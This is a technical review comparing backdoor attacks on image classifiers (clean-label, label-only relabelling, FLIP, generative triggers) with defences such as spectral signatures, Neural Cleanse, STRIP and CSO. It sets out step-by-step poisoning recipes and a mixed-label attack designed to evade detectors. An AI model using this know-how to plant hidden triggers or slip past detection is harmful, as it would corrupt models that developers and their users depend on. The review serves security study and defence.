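| *DFB* | TinyImageNet | 0.025% (25) | Outside images, including the target class | 77.8% | 69.1% (69.2%) |
| *Checkerboard* | CIFAR-10 | 0.04% (20) | Target-class images to poison | 95.7% | 94.6% (94.1%) |
| *Checkerboard* | CIFAR-100 | 0.1% (50) | Target-class images to poison | 96.4% | 76.7% (76.8%) |
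| *Checkerboard* | 100 ImageNet classes | 0.4% (520) | Target-class images to poison | 83.8% | 69.9% (70.3%) |

The success rates are not directly comparable because the experiments differed. At test time, *Sleeper Agent* uses an opaque patch, *Narcissus* triples the strength of its trigger, and *DFB* also strengthens its trigger, while the *Checkerboard* figures are for a trigger of the same strength in training and testing. The papers also differ in their target classes and in how the victim's model was trained.

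Results for the same attack can differ widely between papers. *Checkerboard* tested *Narcissus* on CIFAR-10 with 20 images, a limit of 10 levels and no strengthening at test time. The attack succeeded 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 97.4 percent in the *Narcissus* paper. The stricter limit probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since *Narcissus* reports a success rate of about 30 percent with a limit of only 2 levels. Even with 500 images and what *Checkerboard* describes as the published settings, the rate was 50.1 percent. The lack of strengthening at test time or the different target class may explain some of the gap, but the implementations may also differ.

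Older attacks show similar discrepancies. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, Barni and colleagues' wave trigger succeeded 61 percent of the time in *Wicked Oddities* and 92.5 percent in *Checkerboard*. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable, though each team has an interest in its own attack doing well. *DFB*'s main comparison leaves out *Narcissus*, the closest rival it discusses.

### Do correct labels still make an attack weaker?

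Surveys and research papers commonly state that clean-label attacks succeed less often and need more poisoned images. Nguyen and colleagues add that clean-label attacks can reduce the model's accuracy on clean images. The evidence is clear for ordinary triggers on randomly chosen images. *Narcissus* tested two such triggers on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned images each. With wrong labels, the BadNets patch succeeded 88 percent of the time and the blended trigger 78 percent. With correct labels, the rates were 2.6 and 1.4 percent. To succeed more than 90 percent of the time with correct labels, these attacks had to poison about 70 percent of the target class, and the model's accuracy on that class then fell from 94 to about 85 percent.

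The statement is no longer true of clean-label attacks in general. With the same 25 images, *Narcissus* did better than either wrong-label attack. On TinyImageNet, it succeeded 86 percent of the time, while each wrong-label attack succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. None of the newer attacks in the table lowered clean accuracy by more than about two points, and most lowered it by less than half a point.

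These comparisons favour the clean-label attack because they compare an optimised trigger with simple ones, and an attacker who controls the labels could optimise the trigger too. A fairer test in *Narcissus* compared two optimised triggers, both limited to low frequencies, with 0.8 percent of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned. An existing trigger called Smooth succeeded 90.1 percent of the time with wrong labels but only 12.7 percent with correct ones. The low-frequency *Narcissus* trigger reached 90.3 percent with correct labels. Correct labels therefore still make a given trigger less effective, but a trigger designed for them can make up the difference.

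A clean-label attacker can poison a small share of the training set and still need to control a large share of the target class. In its ImageNet test, *Checkerboard* poisoned 520 images, which made up 0.4 percent of the training set but 40 percent of the target class. The attack's success rate was 84 percent with 520 poisoned images and 59 percent with 460. An attacker who can assign wrong labels doesn't have this limit, because the poisoned images can come from anywhere in the dataset.

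## Can wrong labels alone plant a backdoor?

When a company takes its own training photographs but hires outsiders to label them, a dishonest labeller can see the images and choose their labels but can't alter the images themselves.

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) gives the example of ImageNet. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled its more than 14 million images. Almost anyone can join such a marketplace, and honest workers also make mistakes, so a few deliberate errors may not stand out.

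An attacker who can change only the labels cannot add a trigger to the training images, so the trigger has to be a feature that some of them already contain. The attacker gives those images the target label. To use the backdoor later, the attacker finds a new image with the same feature or edits one to add it.

### Relabelling images by the pixels in one corner

The label-only attack in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, the March 2024 paper, defines its feature with a formula. The attacker takes a small grid of weights $K$, called a kernel, and lays it over the bottom right corner of the image. If the image has $C$ colour channels and $x^{(i)}_{u,v}$ is the pixel value at row $u$ and column $v$ of that corner in channel $i$, the image's score is

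$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{u,v} K_{u,v}\,x^{(i)}_{u,v}.$$

The attack then works as follows:

1. Fill the kernel with random numbers.
2. Calculate the score of every training image and rank the images.
3. Choose a share $\beta$ of the training set to poison, and set a threshold $\alpha$ so that exactly this share scores $\alpha$ or more.
4. Label all the images in that share as the target class and return the labels to the developer, who trains the model.
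5. At test time, take a picture from another class. If it already scores at least $\alpha$, use it unchanged. If not, change the corner just enough to lift it over the threshold.

The score is deliberately simple so that the network learns it before any other pattern that fits the wrong labels. The attacker relabels every image above the threshold because any that kept their correct labels would teach the model to ignore the feature.

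The fifth step has an exact solution. Because the score is a weighted sum, the most efficient way to raise it is to change each pixel in proportion to its weight. To reach a score of $\tau$, the attacker adds the following to the corner of each channel:

$$\Delta = \frac{\tau - g(x)}{C\,\lVert K\rVert_2^2}\,K.$$

The paper sets $\tau$ to the median score of the relabelled images, which leaves a margin above the threshold. It also limits the $L_2$ size of the whole change, so some images may not reach $\tau$.

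For example, suppose there are 100 greyscale training images, the corner is two by two pixels, and the kernel's weights are 1, −1, 1 and 1. The attacker wants to poison 5 percent of the images. The five highest scores are 1.9, 1.7, 1.6, 1.55 and 1.5, so the threshold is 1.5 and the median is 1.6. A test image with corner values of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 scores 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.2, which is 0.4 below the target median. The squared weights add up to 4, so the attacker adds 0.4/4 = 0.1 times the kernel to the corner. The corner values become 0.6, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, which score 1.6.

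The $L_2$ size of this change is 0.2. Raising a single pixel by 0.4 would give the same score, but the change would be twice as large. If the limit were 0.1, the attacker could make only half the change, so the image would score 1.4 and miss the threshold.

### How well did the corner attack work?

The main experiments poisoned 5 percent of the training set. They used a 3 by 3 pixel corner on CIFAR-10 and a 16 by 16 corner on MNIST, because a 3 by 3 corner of an MNIST image is usually blank. The table gives attack success rates at the point in training when clean accuracy was highest.

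| Dataset and model | Images that trigger naturally | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two-layer network | 61.1% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 89.9% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10, SimpleViT (a small vision transformer) | 62.7% | 39.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked much better on pictures that already had the feature than on pictures altered to have it. With only 2 percent of the training set poisoned, it failed on most altered pictures but still had a high chance of success on the natural ones. One likely reason is that the model learned more than the corner score. For instance, pictures with similar corners may also share a bright background, which changing nine pixels does not reproduce.

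The paper also tries a learned kernel, chosen so that the scores of ordinary images vary little relative to the size of the weights. A small change to the corner can then lift more images over the threshold. This kernel raised the success rate for altered images and lowered it for natural ones, probably because the feature is harder for a network to learn. The gain for altered images was larger when the size limit was halved. *Checkerboard* uses a similar idea, with a trigger that changes images in a way they rarely vary naturally.

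Poisoning 5 percent of CIFAR-10 means choosing 2,500 images. The target class was "frog", and the relabelled images came fairly evenly from the other classes, with somewhat more trucks. If a tenth of the chosen images were already frogs, the attacker changed about 2,250 labels, and the frog class grew from 5,000 to 7,250 images. A company that does not know how many frogs it photographed could miss the increase, but a reviewer who looked through the images labelled "frog" would find that almost a third showed something else. This weakens the paper's argument that the random mix of classes makes the wrong labels extremely hard to notice.

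The paper acknowledges that complicated data augmentation could severely disrupt the feature. Even simple flipping and cropping might disrupt it, since Turner and colleagues found that these made a trigger in one corner almost useless. The paper does not test any defences, and leaves both problems to future work.

Setting the threshold requires reading the training images, so a labeller who receives only one batch would have to estimate it from that batch. High-scoring images in the other batches would keep their correct labels and weaken the backdoor.

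### Objects that are already in the picture

The feature can also be something a person would recognise. *Clean-Image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on multi-label models, which list all the objects in a picture instead of choosing one class. The trigger is a combination of objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light. The attacker is a labelling company that finds the training images containing all three and changes their labels. Deleting "traffic light" trains the model to miss traffic lights in such scenes, and adding "truck" trains it to report trucks that are not there.

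A dataset with 80 kinds of object has $2^{80}$ possible combinations, so the attacker first discards those that are too long, too rare or too common. Short combinations worked best. Images that contain only some of the trigger objects keep their correct labels and so teach the model to give the right answer, and a longer combination has more of these partial matches.

Chen and colleagues poisoned 5 percent of two smaller datasets and 1.5 percent of MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. When they deleted one object from the lists, the backdoored models missed it in 85 to 96 percent of test images containing the full combination. These figures count only images that an unpoisoned model classified correctly. The paper's headline figure of 98 percent is the highest rate reached during training. Mean average precision, a standard measure of accuracy for multi-label models, fell by 0.3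 to 1.5 points.

The attacker can trigger this backdoor without editing the image, by finding or arranging a scene with the right objects. It could also activate by accident, since a street with pedestrians, cars and a traffic light is a common scene.

*Natural Backdoor Datasets* applies the idea to ordinary single-label classifiers. It aims to help researchers study physical triggers without taking thousands of photographs. A program maps which objects appear together in an existing image collection and looks for one, such as jeans or a chair, that often appears with many others. The researcher then labels the pictures containing that object as the target class.

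With 20 percent of the training data poisoned in this way, the attack succeeded on 68 percent of pictures with the trigger object, and clean accuracy fell from 79 to 72 percent. The program also selects classes that rarely appear together. Without this step, clean accuracy was 58 percent. A hired labeller could not make this selection, because the company decides which classes and images to use.

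A natural trigger can work even in a model that no one has attacked. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 patterns that worked like backdoors. Experiments with natural triggers therefore need to compare the poisoned model with one trained on correct labels, as Chen and colleagues did.

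### Choosing labels to suit a given trigger

The attacks above use whatever feature the training images offer. Jha and colleagues instead start with a trigger the attacker has already chosen, and look for wrong labels that will make a model respond to it. Their attack is called FLIP, short for "Flipping Labels to Inject Poison":

1. Train "expert" models on a conventionally poisoned dataset, in which images carry the trigger and the target label. Save the weights $\theta_k$ at each step $k$.
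2. Start from one of these saved sets of weights and take two separate training steps. The first uses the expert's poisoned images and leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. The second uses the clean versions of those images with adjustable labels and leads to $\phi_{k+1}$.
3. Adjust the labels to bring the two results closer together, and repeat from many points in the experts' training.
4. Convert the adjusted labels, which are mixtures of several classes, into ordinary ones. Change only those that most strongly favour a wrong class.

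In the third step, the attacker minimises

$$\frac{\lVert\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\rVert^2}.$$

Both training steps start from the same weights, so this is equivalent to matching their gradients. *Sleeper Agent* also matches gradients, but it changes pixels and keeps the labels. If the match were perfect throughout training, a developer using clean images and FLIP's mixed labels would end up with the expert's backdoored model. In practice the match is imperfect, and converting the labels makes it worse.

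In the main test, the attack made a ResNet-32 classify CIFAR-10 truck images containing the trigger as deer. The table gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, both in percent.

| Labels changed | Share of the training set | Faint sine wave | Patches in all four corners | Three altered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 92.4 / 0.1 | 92.5 / 0.0 | 92.6 / 0.0 |
| 300 | 0.6% | 92.1 / 54.9 | 92.0 / 95.3 | 91.7 / 6.0 |
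| 500 | 1% | 91.7 / 87.2 | 91.6 / 99.6 | 91.2 / 10.8 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 90.7 / 99.4 | 90.8 / 99.5 | 90.0 / 21.2 |
| 1,500 | 3% | 89.9 / 99.8 | 89.9 / 99.9 | 88.9 / 29.9 |

FLIP planted every trigger well except the three altered pixels, perhaps because ordinary photographs contain little that resembles them. The attack was also weaker when the trigger had to work on every class instead of only trucks, and on TinyImageNet, where 1,500 wrong labels gave a success rate of 57 percent.

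Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated two of these tests with 1,500 wrong labels. Their success rate was 99.7 percent for the sine wave, almost the same as in the original test, but 32.4 percent for a corner patch. Their patch changes nine pixels, enough for one corner, while Jha and colleagues put a patch in all four, which may explain part of the difference.

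Dey and Islam also found that 1,297 of the 1,500 changed labels were on pictures of trucks, and that 1,209 of the new labels were "deer". FLIP does not require either choice, but its optimisation still produced something close to ordinary relabelling. Choosing the right trucks is still important, because Jha and colleagues needed about ten times as many wrong labels as FLIP when they relabelled random trucks as deer.

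They got similarly poor results when they ranked images by how closely their pixels matched the trigger and relabelled the highest-ranked. This resembles the corner attack, which also ranks images by a weighted sum of pixels but can use any kernel and adjust the change to suit each test image.

FLIP needs more preparation and more knowledge than the corner attack. Jha and colleagues trained 50 expert models and, in the tests above, knew the victim's architecture and training images. Knowing the images mattered more than knowing the model. Labels prepared for a ResNet-32 still gave a success rate of 98 percent on a ResNet-18. When the developer retrained only the last layer of a large pre-trained vision transformer, the rate was 40 percent.

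The labeller can also be another model. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on clean images, using a "teacher" model's outputs as the labels. This normally removes backdoors. In one test, an ordinary backdoor worked 99.9 percent of the time in the teacher but only 0.2 percent of the time in the student. Jha and colleagues got around this by having the teacher output FLIP's mixed labels, which are more effective than ordinary labels because they are not limited to a single class.

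### Was the March 2024 attack the first?

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* says that, to its authors' knowledge, it is the first to carry out an invisible backdoor attack on general image classification without altering training images. It mentions only one earlier label-only attack, by Chen and colleagues, which it does not count as a traditional backdoor attack because the attacker cannot add the trigger to any clean image and the method does not work for single-label models.

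| Date | Work | Type of model | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | *Natural Backdoor Datasets* | Single-label | An object already in the photographs |
| 2023 | Chen and colleagues | Multi-label | A combination of objects |
| October 2023 | Jha and colleagues | Single-label | A chosen pattern, added at test time |
| March 2024 | *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* | Single-label | A high corner score, natural or added |

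The objections to Chen and colleagues' attack do not apply to FLIP. FLIP attacks single-label classifiers, its attacker can add the trigger to any picture, and its sine-wave trigger is faint, changing pixel values by at most 6 levels out of 255. FLIP appeared five months before the March 2024 paper, so that paper's claim to be first is wrong. The corner attack is still much simpler than FLIP because it needs no surrogate model.

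Chen and colleagues also call their attack the first of its kind, though they limit one version of the claim to multi-label models. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* had already planted backdoors by relabelling unaltered photographs, though it did so as a research tool. Jha and colleagues mention an even earlier label-only attack, which Ge and colleagues published in 2021. That attack targets knowledge distillation and lets the attacker design the trigger. Jha and colleagues claim more narrowly that FLIP is the first label-only attack that works for a given trigger.

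### Why wrong labels reduce clean accuracy

In a label-only attack, the trigger is a feature of ordinary images, so some of the developer's test images will have it. Each one that activates the backdoor counts as an error.

If the test images in the corner attack resemble the training images, about 5 percent of them score above the threshold, and roughly nine tenths of those are not frogs. The ResNet20 model assigned 89.9 percent of such non-frog images to the frog class, so it would misclassify about 4 percent of all test images this way (0.05 × 0.9 × 0.899). Most of them would otherwise have been classified correctly, so this effect should lower clean accuracy by nearly 4 points.

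*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes the fall in accuracy as directly proportional to the poisoning rate. An extended version says more cautiously that higher rates tend to go with larger falls, but that the size of the fall depends on what the model learns. FLIP fits this pattern, since changing 3 percent of the labels reduced clean accuracy by about 2.5 points.

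The average over all classes can hide a larger drop in one class. When Xu and colleagues repeated Chen and colleagues' multi-label attack on one dataset, average precision was 91.8 percent over all classes but 74.8 percent for the attacked class. A developer who checked each class separately would probably notice the drop.

### Finding a feature that needs few wrong labels

Xu and colleagues reduce the number of wrong labels needed by looking for a feature that a model can learn from very few examples. Some training images must already have the feature, a network must be able to tell easily which ones do, and the feature should have little to do with the classes the model is learning. In their illustration, the feature is the background colour.

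Their attack, called Generative Clean-Image Backdoors, uses three networks to find such a feature. A generator $G$ takes a real image $x$, its class $y$ and a switch $c$ that is either 0 or 1, and returns a new version of the image. A discriminator $D$ tries to tell the new versions from real images, which pushes the generator to make realistic changes. A recogniser $Q$ tries to work out the position of the switch, which pushes the generator to make the two versions easy to tell apart. In the extended version, the training objective is

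$$\min_{G,Q}\max_D\; \mathbb{E}[\log D(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(\hat{x},y))] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log Q(c\mid\hat{x},y)],$$

where $\hat{x}=G(x,c,y)$ and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the recogniser's task. Because the networks receive the class and the switch is set at random, the switch should control something other than the class.

After training the networks, the attacker runs the recogniser on real training images from the other classes and relabels those that look most like images generated with the switch set to 1. At test time, the attacker runs a new image through the generator with the switch set to 1.

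The extended version also shows when this should work. Suppose the victim's model fails to give the target label to a share $\delta$ of images like the relabelled ones. Let $\epsilon$ be the total variation distance between those images and the generator's, which is the most by which the probability of any outcome can differ between the two groups. Then

$$\text{attack success rate} \ge 1-\delta-\epsilon.$$

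For example, if $\delta$ is 2 percent and $\epsilon$ is 5 percent, the attack must succeed at least 93 percent of the time. In practice, $\epsilon$ is hard to measure, so the evidence that the attack works comes from experiments.

Across six datasets, the attack had an average success rate of 92.1 percent at a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent, and clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points. The earlier label-only attack shown for comparison had a success rate of 50.9 percent at a poisoning rate of 10 percent, and clean accuracy fell by 8.6 points. In both cases the loss of accuracy is close to the poisoning rate, so each wrong label seems to do about the same damage. The new attack does less damage overall because it needs far fewer wrong labels.

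Xu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Version of the attack | 1% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned | 0.1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Networks not told the class | 98.9% | 93.1% | 85.3% |
| Darkest images relabelled, no recogniser loss | 42.9% | 11.4% | 2.9% |
| No discriminator | 9.0% | 4.1% | 1.9% |

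Without the discriminator, the generator probably learned to fool the recogniser with changes that do not occur in real images, so the relabelled images did not teach the victim's model to respond to those changes. Darkness is a natural feature and easy to see, but it was a poor trigger in this test. On CIFAR-100, the complete attack succeeded 92.1 percent of the time at a rate of 0.5 percent, but only 45.9 percent of the time at a rate of 0.1 percent.

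The conference version of the paper defines the poisoning rate as a share of the whole training set, while the extended version defines it as a share of the images outside the target class. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 0.5 percent therefore means 250 wrong labels in the conference version and 225 in the extended version.

The attack also works for a labeller who sees only part of the data. With access to a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, it succeeded 90.3 percent of the time and reduced clean accuracy by 0.15 points. FLIP succeeded 20.4 percent of the time with the same access.

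Xu and colleagues report much worse results for FLIP than Jha and colleagues do, and describe it as highly sensitive to the victim's architecture. Jha and colleagues, by contrast, found that labels prepared for one network worked well on another. The results may differ partly because Xu and colleagues required the trigger to work on every class, while Jha and colleagues' main tests used only trucks. Xu and colleagues also rate the March 2024 attack as ineffective because its success rate on CIFAR-10 is below 50 percent. The rate is that low for altered images, but not for images that trigger the backdoor naturally.

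Their own attack requires more editing at test time than the corner attack, which changes a few pixels by a limited amount. The generator can alter the whole picture as long as the result looks realistic. The attacker also has to give the generator the picture's class. A person looking at one photograph can do this easily, but an automated attack would have to guess the class, and the extended version does not test how well that would work.

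## Which defences work against each kind of attack?

Tsipras and colleagues argued for backdoor attacks with correct labels by showing how easily a developer could find wrong ones. They trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, then measured its loss on 50,000 training images, 100 of which had the BadNets trigger and a wrong label. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, whereas a random 300 would include fewer than one on average.

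Anyone looking through those 300 images would see several that plainly do not match their labels, and would know something was wrong with the dataset. Deleting them would not stop the attack, because about 80 poisoned images would remain, and 75 were enough in the same team's tests.

This check still catches mislabelled images when the trigger is invisible. The screening classifier was trained only on clean images, so it has not learned to respond to the trigger. It gives a frog labelled "truck" a high loss with or without a faint pattern, and the person who reviews the image sees that the label is wrong. Poisoned images with correct labels get past the check because a picture of a bird labelled "bird" normally has a low loss, and if one does rank high, the reviewer sees a correct label and passes it.

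Label-only attacks should be about as exposed as BadNets, since they consist entirely of wrong labels, although honest labelling mistakes would rank high too.

This check requires the doctored training set, which a customer who receives only a finished model does not have.

### Looking for outliers in feature space

A developer who has the training set but no clean images can train a network on the suspect data and look at how it represents each image. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, do this separately for each class:

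1. Compute the features $\varphi(x_i)$ of every image with that label, and subtract their average $\bar\varphi$.
2. Find the direction $v$ in which the features vary most.
3. Give each image the score $\tau_i = \big((\varphi(x_i)-\bar\varphi)\cdot v\big)^2$.
4. Delete the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the attacker is assumed to have poisoned.

The developer then retrains the network from scratch on the remaining images.

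The method assumes that the poisoned images lie far from the clean ones. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class (less than half), let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average features of the clean and poisoned images, and let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that a threshold along $v$ puts less than a share $\varepsilon$ of each group on the wrong side if

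$$\lVert \mu_D-\mu_W\rVert_2^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The formula requires the averages to be about 7.7σ apart if a tenth of the class is poisoned, and 20σ apart if 1.5 percent is. The method may still work at shorter distances, but the formula shows why a small number of poisoned images is harder to find.

In tests on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small mark to one class. The method usually removed all or nearly all of them, and retraining brought the attack success rate to within about one percentage point of a clean model's. The method did not work on raw pixels. Training strengthens the network's response to the mark because the mark predicts the wrong label, and this makes the difference between poisoned and clean images larger.

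When poisoned images have correct labels, the network can recognise the object and is less likely to separate them from the other images. Saha and colleagues tested spectral signatures on their hidden-trigger attack and gave the defence an advantage by specifying which class to examine. Of 800 images, 100 were poisoned and the defence flagged 135. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes and almost half in its best case. Flagging 135 images at random would have found about 17. The low detection rate is somewhat surprising because the attack moves the poisoned images' features towards another class, but Saha and colleagues report that these features remained close to those of clean target images.

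*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) also compares features within each class. The method takes the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, compresses them to a few dimensions and divides the images into two clusters. A clean class tends to split roughly in half, whereas in a poisoned class the smaller cluster contains the poisoned images. The clustering separated more than 99 percent of the poisoned samples from the clean ones in the paper's poisoned datasets, which included handwritten digits and stop signs with a Post-it note.

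The method assumes that a poisoned image still has the features of its original class as well as the trigger, so the developer can check a suspect cluster by retraining the network without it and then using the network to classify the omitted images. If most of the images labelled "speed limit" are classified as stop signs, the cluster is poisoned. A clean-label attack would pass this test even if the clustering isolated every poisoned image, because the retrained network's classifications would match the labels.

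### Searching the finished model for a trigger

A customer with no access to the training data can look for the backdoor in the model itself. The best-known method comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*. For each class $t$, a program looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign other images to $t$. With a mask $m$ for the patch's position and strength and a pattern $p$ for its colours, it minimises

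$$\sum_{x} L\big((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p,\; t,\; \theta\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert$$

over a set of clean images, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours a small patch. Turning every picture into a "bird" normally takes a large change. If the attacker has planted a backdoor for "bird", the change need be no larger than the trigger, so one class has a much smaller patch than the rest.

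The comparison works only if most classes are free of backdoors and the trigger is small and works on almost any image. Correct training labels do not violate any of these assumptions. Input-Aware violates the last assumption because each of its triggers works on only one image, and a trigger that works on only one source class violates it too. A visible trigger can also escape detection if it is large enough, as with the Hello Kitty pattern that covers the whole image.

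*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) tries to remove the backdoor without finding the trigger. *BadNets* had found neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. Liu and colleagues therefore run clean images through the model, record how active each neuron in the last convolutional layer is, and delete neurons, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount, such as 4 points.

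Deleting neurons reduced the attack's success rate from 99 to 0 percent for a face-recognition backdoor triggered by sunglasses. For a traffic-sign backdoor triggered by a Post-it note, the rate fell only from 98 to 35 percent. The backdoors stopped working only after the layer had lost 68 to 82 percent of its neurons, which shows that these networks had a lot of spare capacity.

Pruning assumes that the backdoor and the normal task use different neurons. Liu and colleagues built an attack that makes them use the same ones, which requires the attacker to control the training. They countered it by briefly retraining the pruned model on clean images. In some cases, this cut the attack's success rate to 0 percent and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. When Wang and colleagues pruned a traffic-sign classifier, however, its performance dropped rapidly.

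### Testing each input as it arrives

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, leave the model alone and examine the pictures sent to it. Their program blends each incoming picture with many random ones and records the model's predictions for the blends. Mixing a handwritten 8 with a 5, a 3 or a 0 normally gives varied answers. If the 8 contains the trigger, the model keeps giving the target class. The program measures the variety as entropy, averaged over $N$ blends:

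$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c} p_{n,c}\log_2 p_{n,c},$$

where $p_{n,c}$ is the probability the model gives class $c$ for blend $n$. A low value means that the model keeps giving the same answer with high confidence, and the program rejects the picture.

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. When they set its threshold to reject 1 percent of clean pictures, less than 1 percent of triggered pictures got through. The size of the trigger made little difference, so STRIP can catch large patterns that Neural Cleanse may miss.

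STRIP relies on the trigger working whatever else is in the picture. An Input-Aware trigger must match its picture, and blending changes that picture, so the classifier's predictions should vary as they do for a clean picture. A faint trigger may also become too weak after blending. The training labels make no difference to STRIP, so a clean-label attack whose trigger works on every class has no obvious protection from it.

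The survey by Abbasi and colleagues similarly concludes that older defences, as a class, work against a patch that the attacker reuses but are less effective against triggers that depend on the image. For attacks that edit a model's weights, the survey recommends checking where the model came from and whether anyone has altered its files, since inspecting the training data cannot help.

### Making the search more sensitive

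Searching for triggers becomes unreliable when a class without a backdoor has very distinctive features. If a model recognises frogs well, for example, it may be unusually easy to alter other images so that the model labels them "frog", and a weak backdoor for another class then no longer stands out. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) addresses this by making the search avoid the ordinary features of each class.

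Their method, CSO, is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, in which each class has a weight vector $w_k$ and an input $z$ gets the score $w_k\cdot z$. For some common training methods, the weights of a clean class are a weighted sum of its training images. Any pattern at right angles to all of those images therefore scores exactly zero. The target class has also learned from poisoned images, which add a component $b_\perp$ that its clean images cannot produce. If the search considers only patterns of length 1 at right angles to the clean images, the best possible scores are

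$$\max_z\, w_k\cdot z = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{for a clean class},\\ \lVert b_\perp\rVert > 0 & \text{for the target class.}\end{cases}$$

The separation is less clean in a deep network. Yang and colleagues use ten clean images per class to estimate which features the model relies on to recognise that class. They then modify an existing detector to penalise candidate triggers that resemble those features. They mostly combine this method, CSO, with MMBD, a detector that searches for the input that raises one class's score furthest above all others.

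The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, in percent. A detector succeeded only if it flagged the model and identified the right target class. Each figure covers five runs on each of ten models. Poisoning rates are shares of the whole training set. PT-RED looks for a small pattern added to the image, while UNICORN and BTI-DBF try to learn how the attacker applies the trigger. The top row gives the share of clean models that each detector correctly passed.

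| Attack and poisoning rate | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | MMBD | MMBD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72 | 62 | 52 | 0 | 86 | 96 |
| BadNets, 0.1% | 90 | 0 | 54 | 72 | 82 | 92 |
| Faint chessboard, 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 52 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One pixel, 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 38 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Blended patch, 5% | 82 | 90 | 76 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| WaNet, 5% | 26 | 46 | 56 | 34 | 90 | 88 |
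| Input-Aware, 5% | 44 | 4 | 34 | 32 | 76 | 84 |
| Label-consistent, 5% | 0 | 10 | 74 | 4 | 30 | 76 |
| BppAttack, 1% | 0 | 10 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 36 |

CSO helped most with the label-consistent attack and BppAttack, and it also reduced false alarms. Among the other detectors, BTI-DBF flagged every clean model and UNICORN flagged almost half of them, so their successes are less meaningful than they seem.

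The detection rates here are lower than those in the detectors' own papers because Yang and colleagues used the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked well. UNICORN's paper reports detecting 95 percent of BadNets models at a poisoning rate of 5 percent, compared with 54 percent here at 0.1 percent. When Yang and colleagues raised the poisoning rate to 10 percent for the last four attacks in the table, MMBD with CSO detected between 88 and 100 percent of the models. For the label-consistent attack, however, poisoning 10 percent of CIFAR-10 means poisoning the whole target class. Tsipras and colleagues found that this ruins the model's accuracy on that class, so the 100 percent detection rate for the attack is weak evidence of how well MMBD with CSO would detect a realistic one.

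The results also vary by dataset, which complicates the claims that WaNet and BppAttack evade Neural Cleanse. On German traffic signs, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in 72 percent of WaNet models and in all the BppAttack models. Input-Aware's claim is better supported. Neural Cleanse detected its backdoor in 10 percent of cases on traffic signs and never on TinyImageNet, where MMBD with CSO detected it in only 28 percent.

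Clean-label attacks also vary widely in how easily they are detected. On CIFAR-10, MMBD detected every model with Barni and colleagues' wave trigger but only 16 percent of those attacked with *Narcissus*. CSO raised the detection rate for *Narcissus* to 56 percent. Correct labels protect an attack from someone who checks the dataset, but they do not reliably hide the backdoor in the trained model.

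### An attack that mixes wrong and correct labels

Yang and colleagues also designed a mixed-label attack that is harder for detectors to find. An ordinary backdoor meant for one source class often works on other classes too, which makes it easier to detect. The mixed-label attack adds the trigger to some source-class images and gives them the target label. It also adds the trigger to images from other classes but keeps their correct labels, so the model learns to respond to the trigger only on the source class. The attacker supplies data but has no access to training.

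In the experiment below, 50 CIFAR-10 images, or 0.1 percent of the training set, had the trigger and a wrong label. The table shows the effect of adding correctly labelled images with the trigger. The third column counts triggered images from classes that the attacker did not mean to affect.

| Added images with correct labels | Attack success rate | Other classes sent to the target | Detected by MMBD with CSO |
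|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.2% | 54.3% | 96% |
| 25 | 93.6% | 29.3% | 76% |
| 50 | 92.1% | 24.6% | 70% |
| 100 | 87.1% | 12.5% | 62% |
| 150 | 88.9% | 11.8% | 46% |

The attack stayed almost as strong, but the detection rate fell by more than half. Other detectors also did worse. Neural Cleanse's detection rate was 48 percent with 50 added images, compared with 94 percent for the ordinary one-source attack. On a vision transformer, MMBD with CSO found 20 percent of the mixed-label backdoors, and MMBD alone found none.

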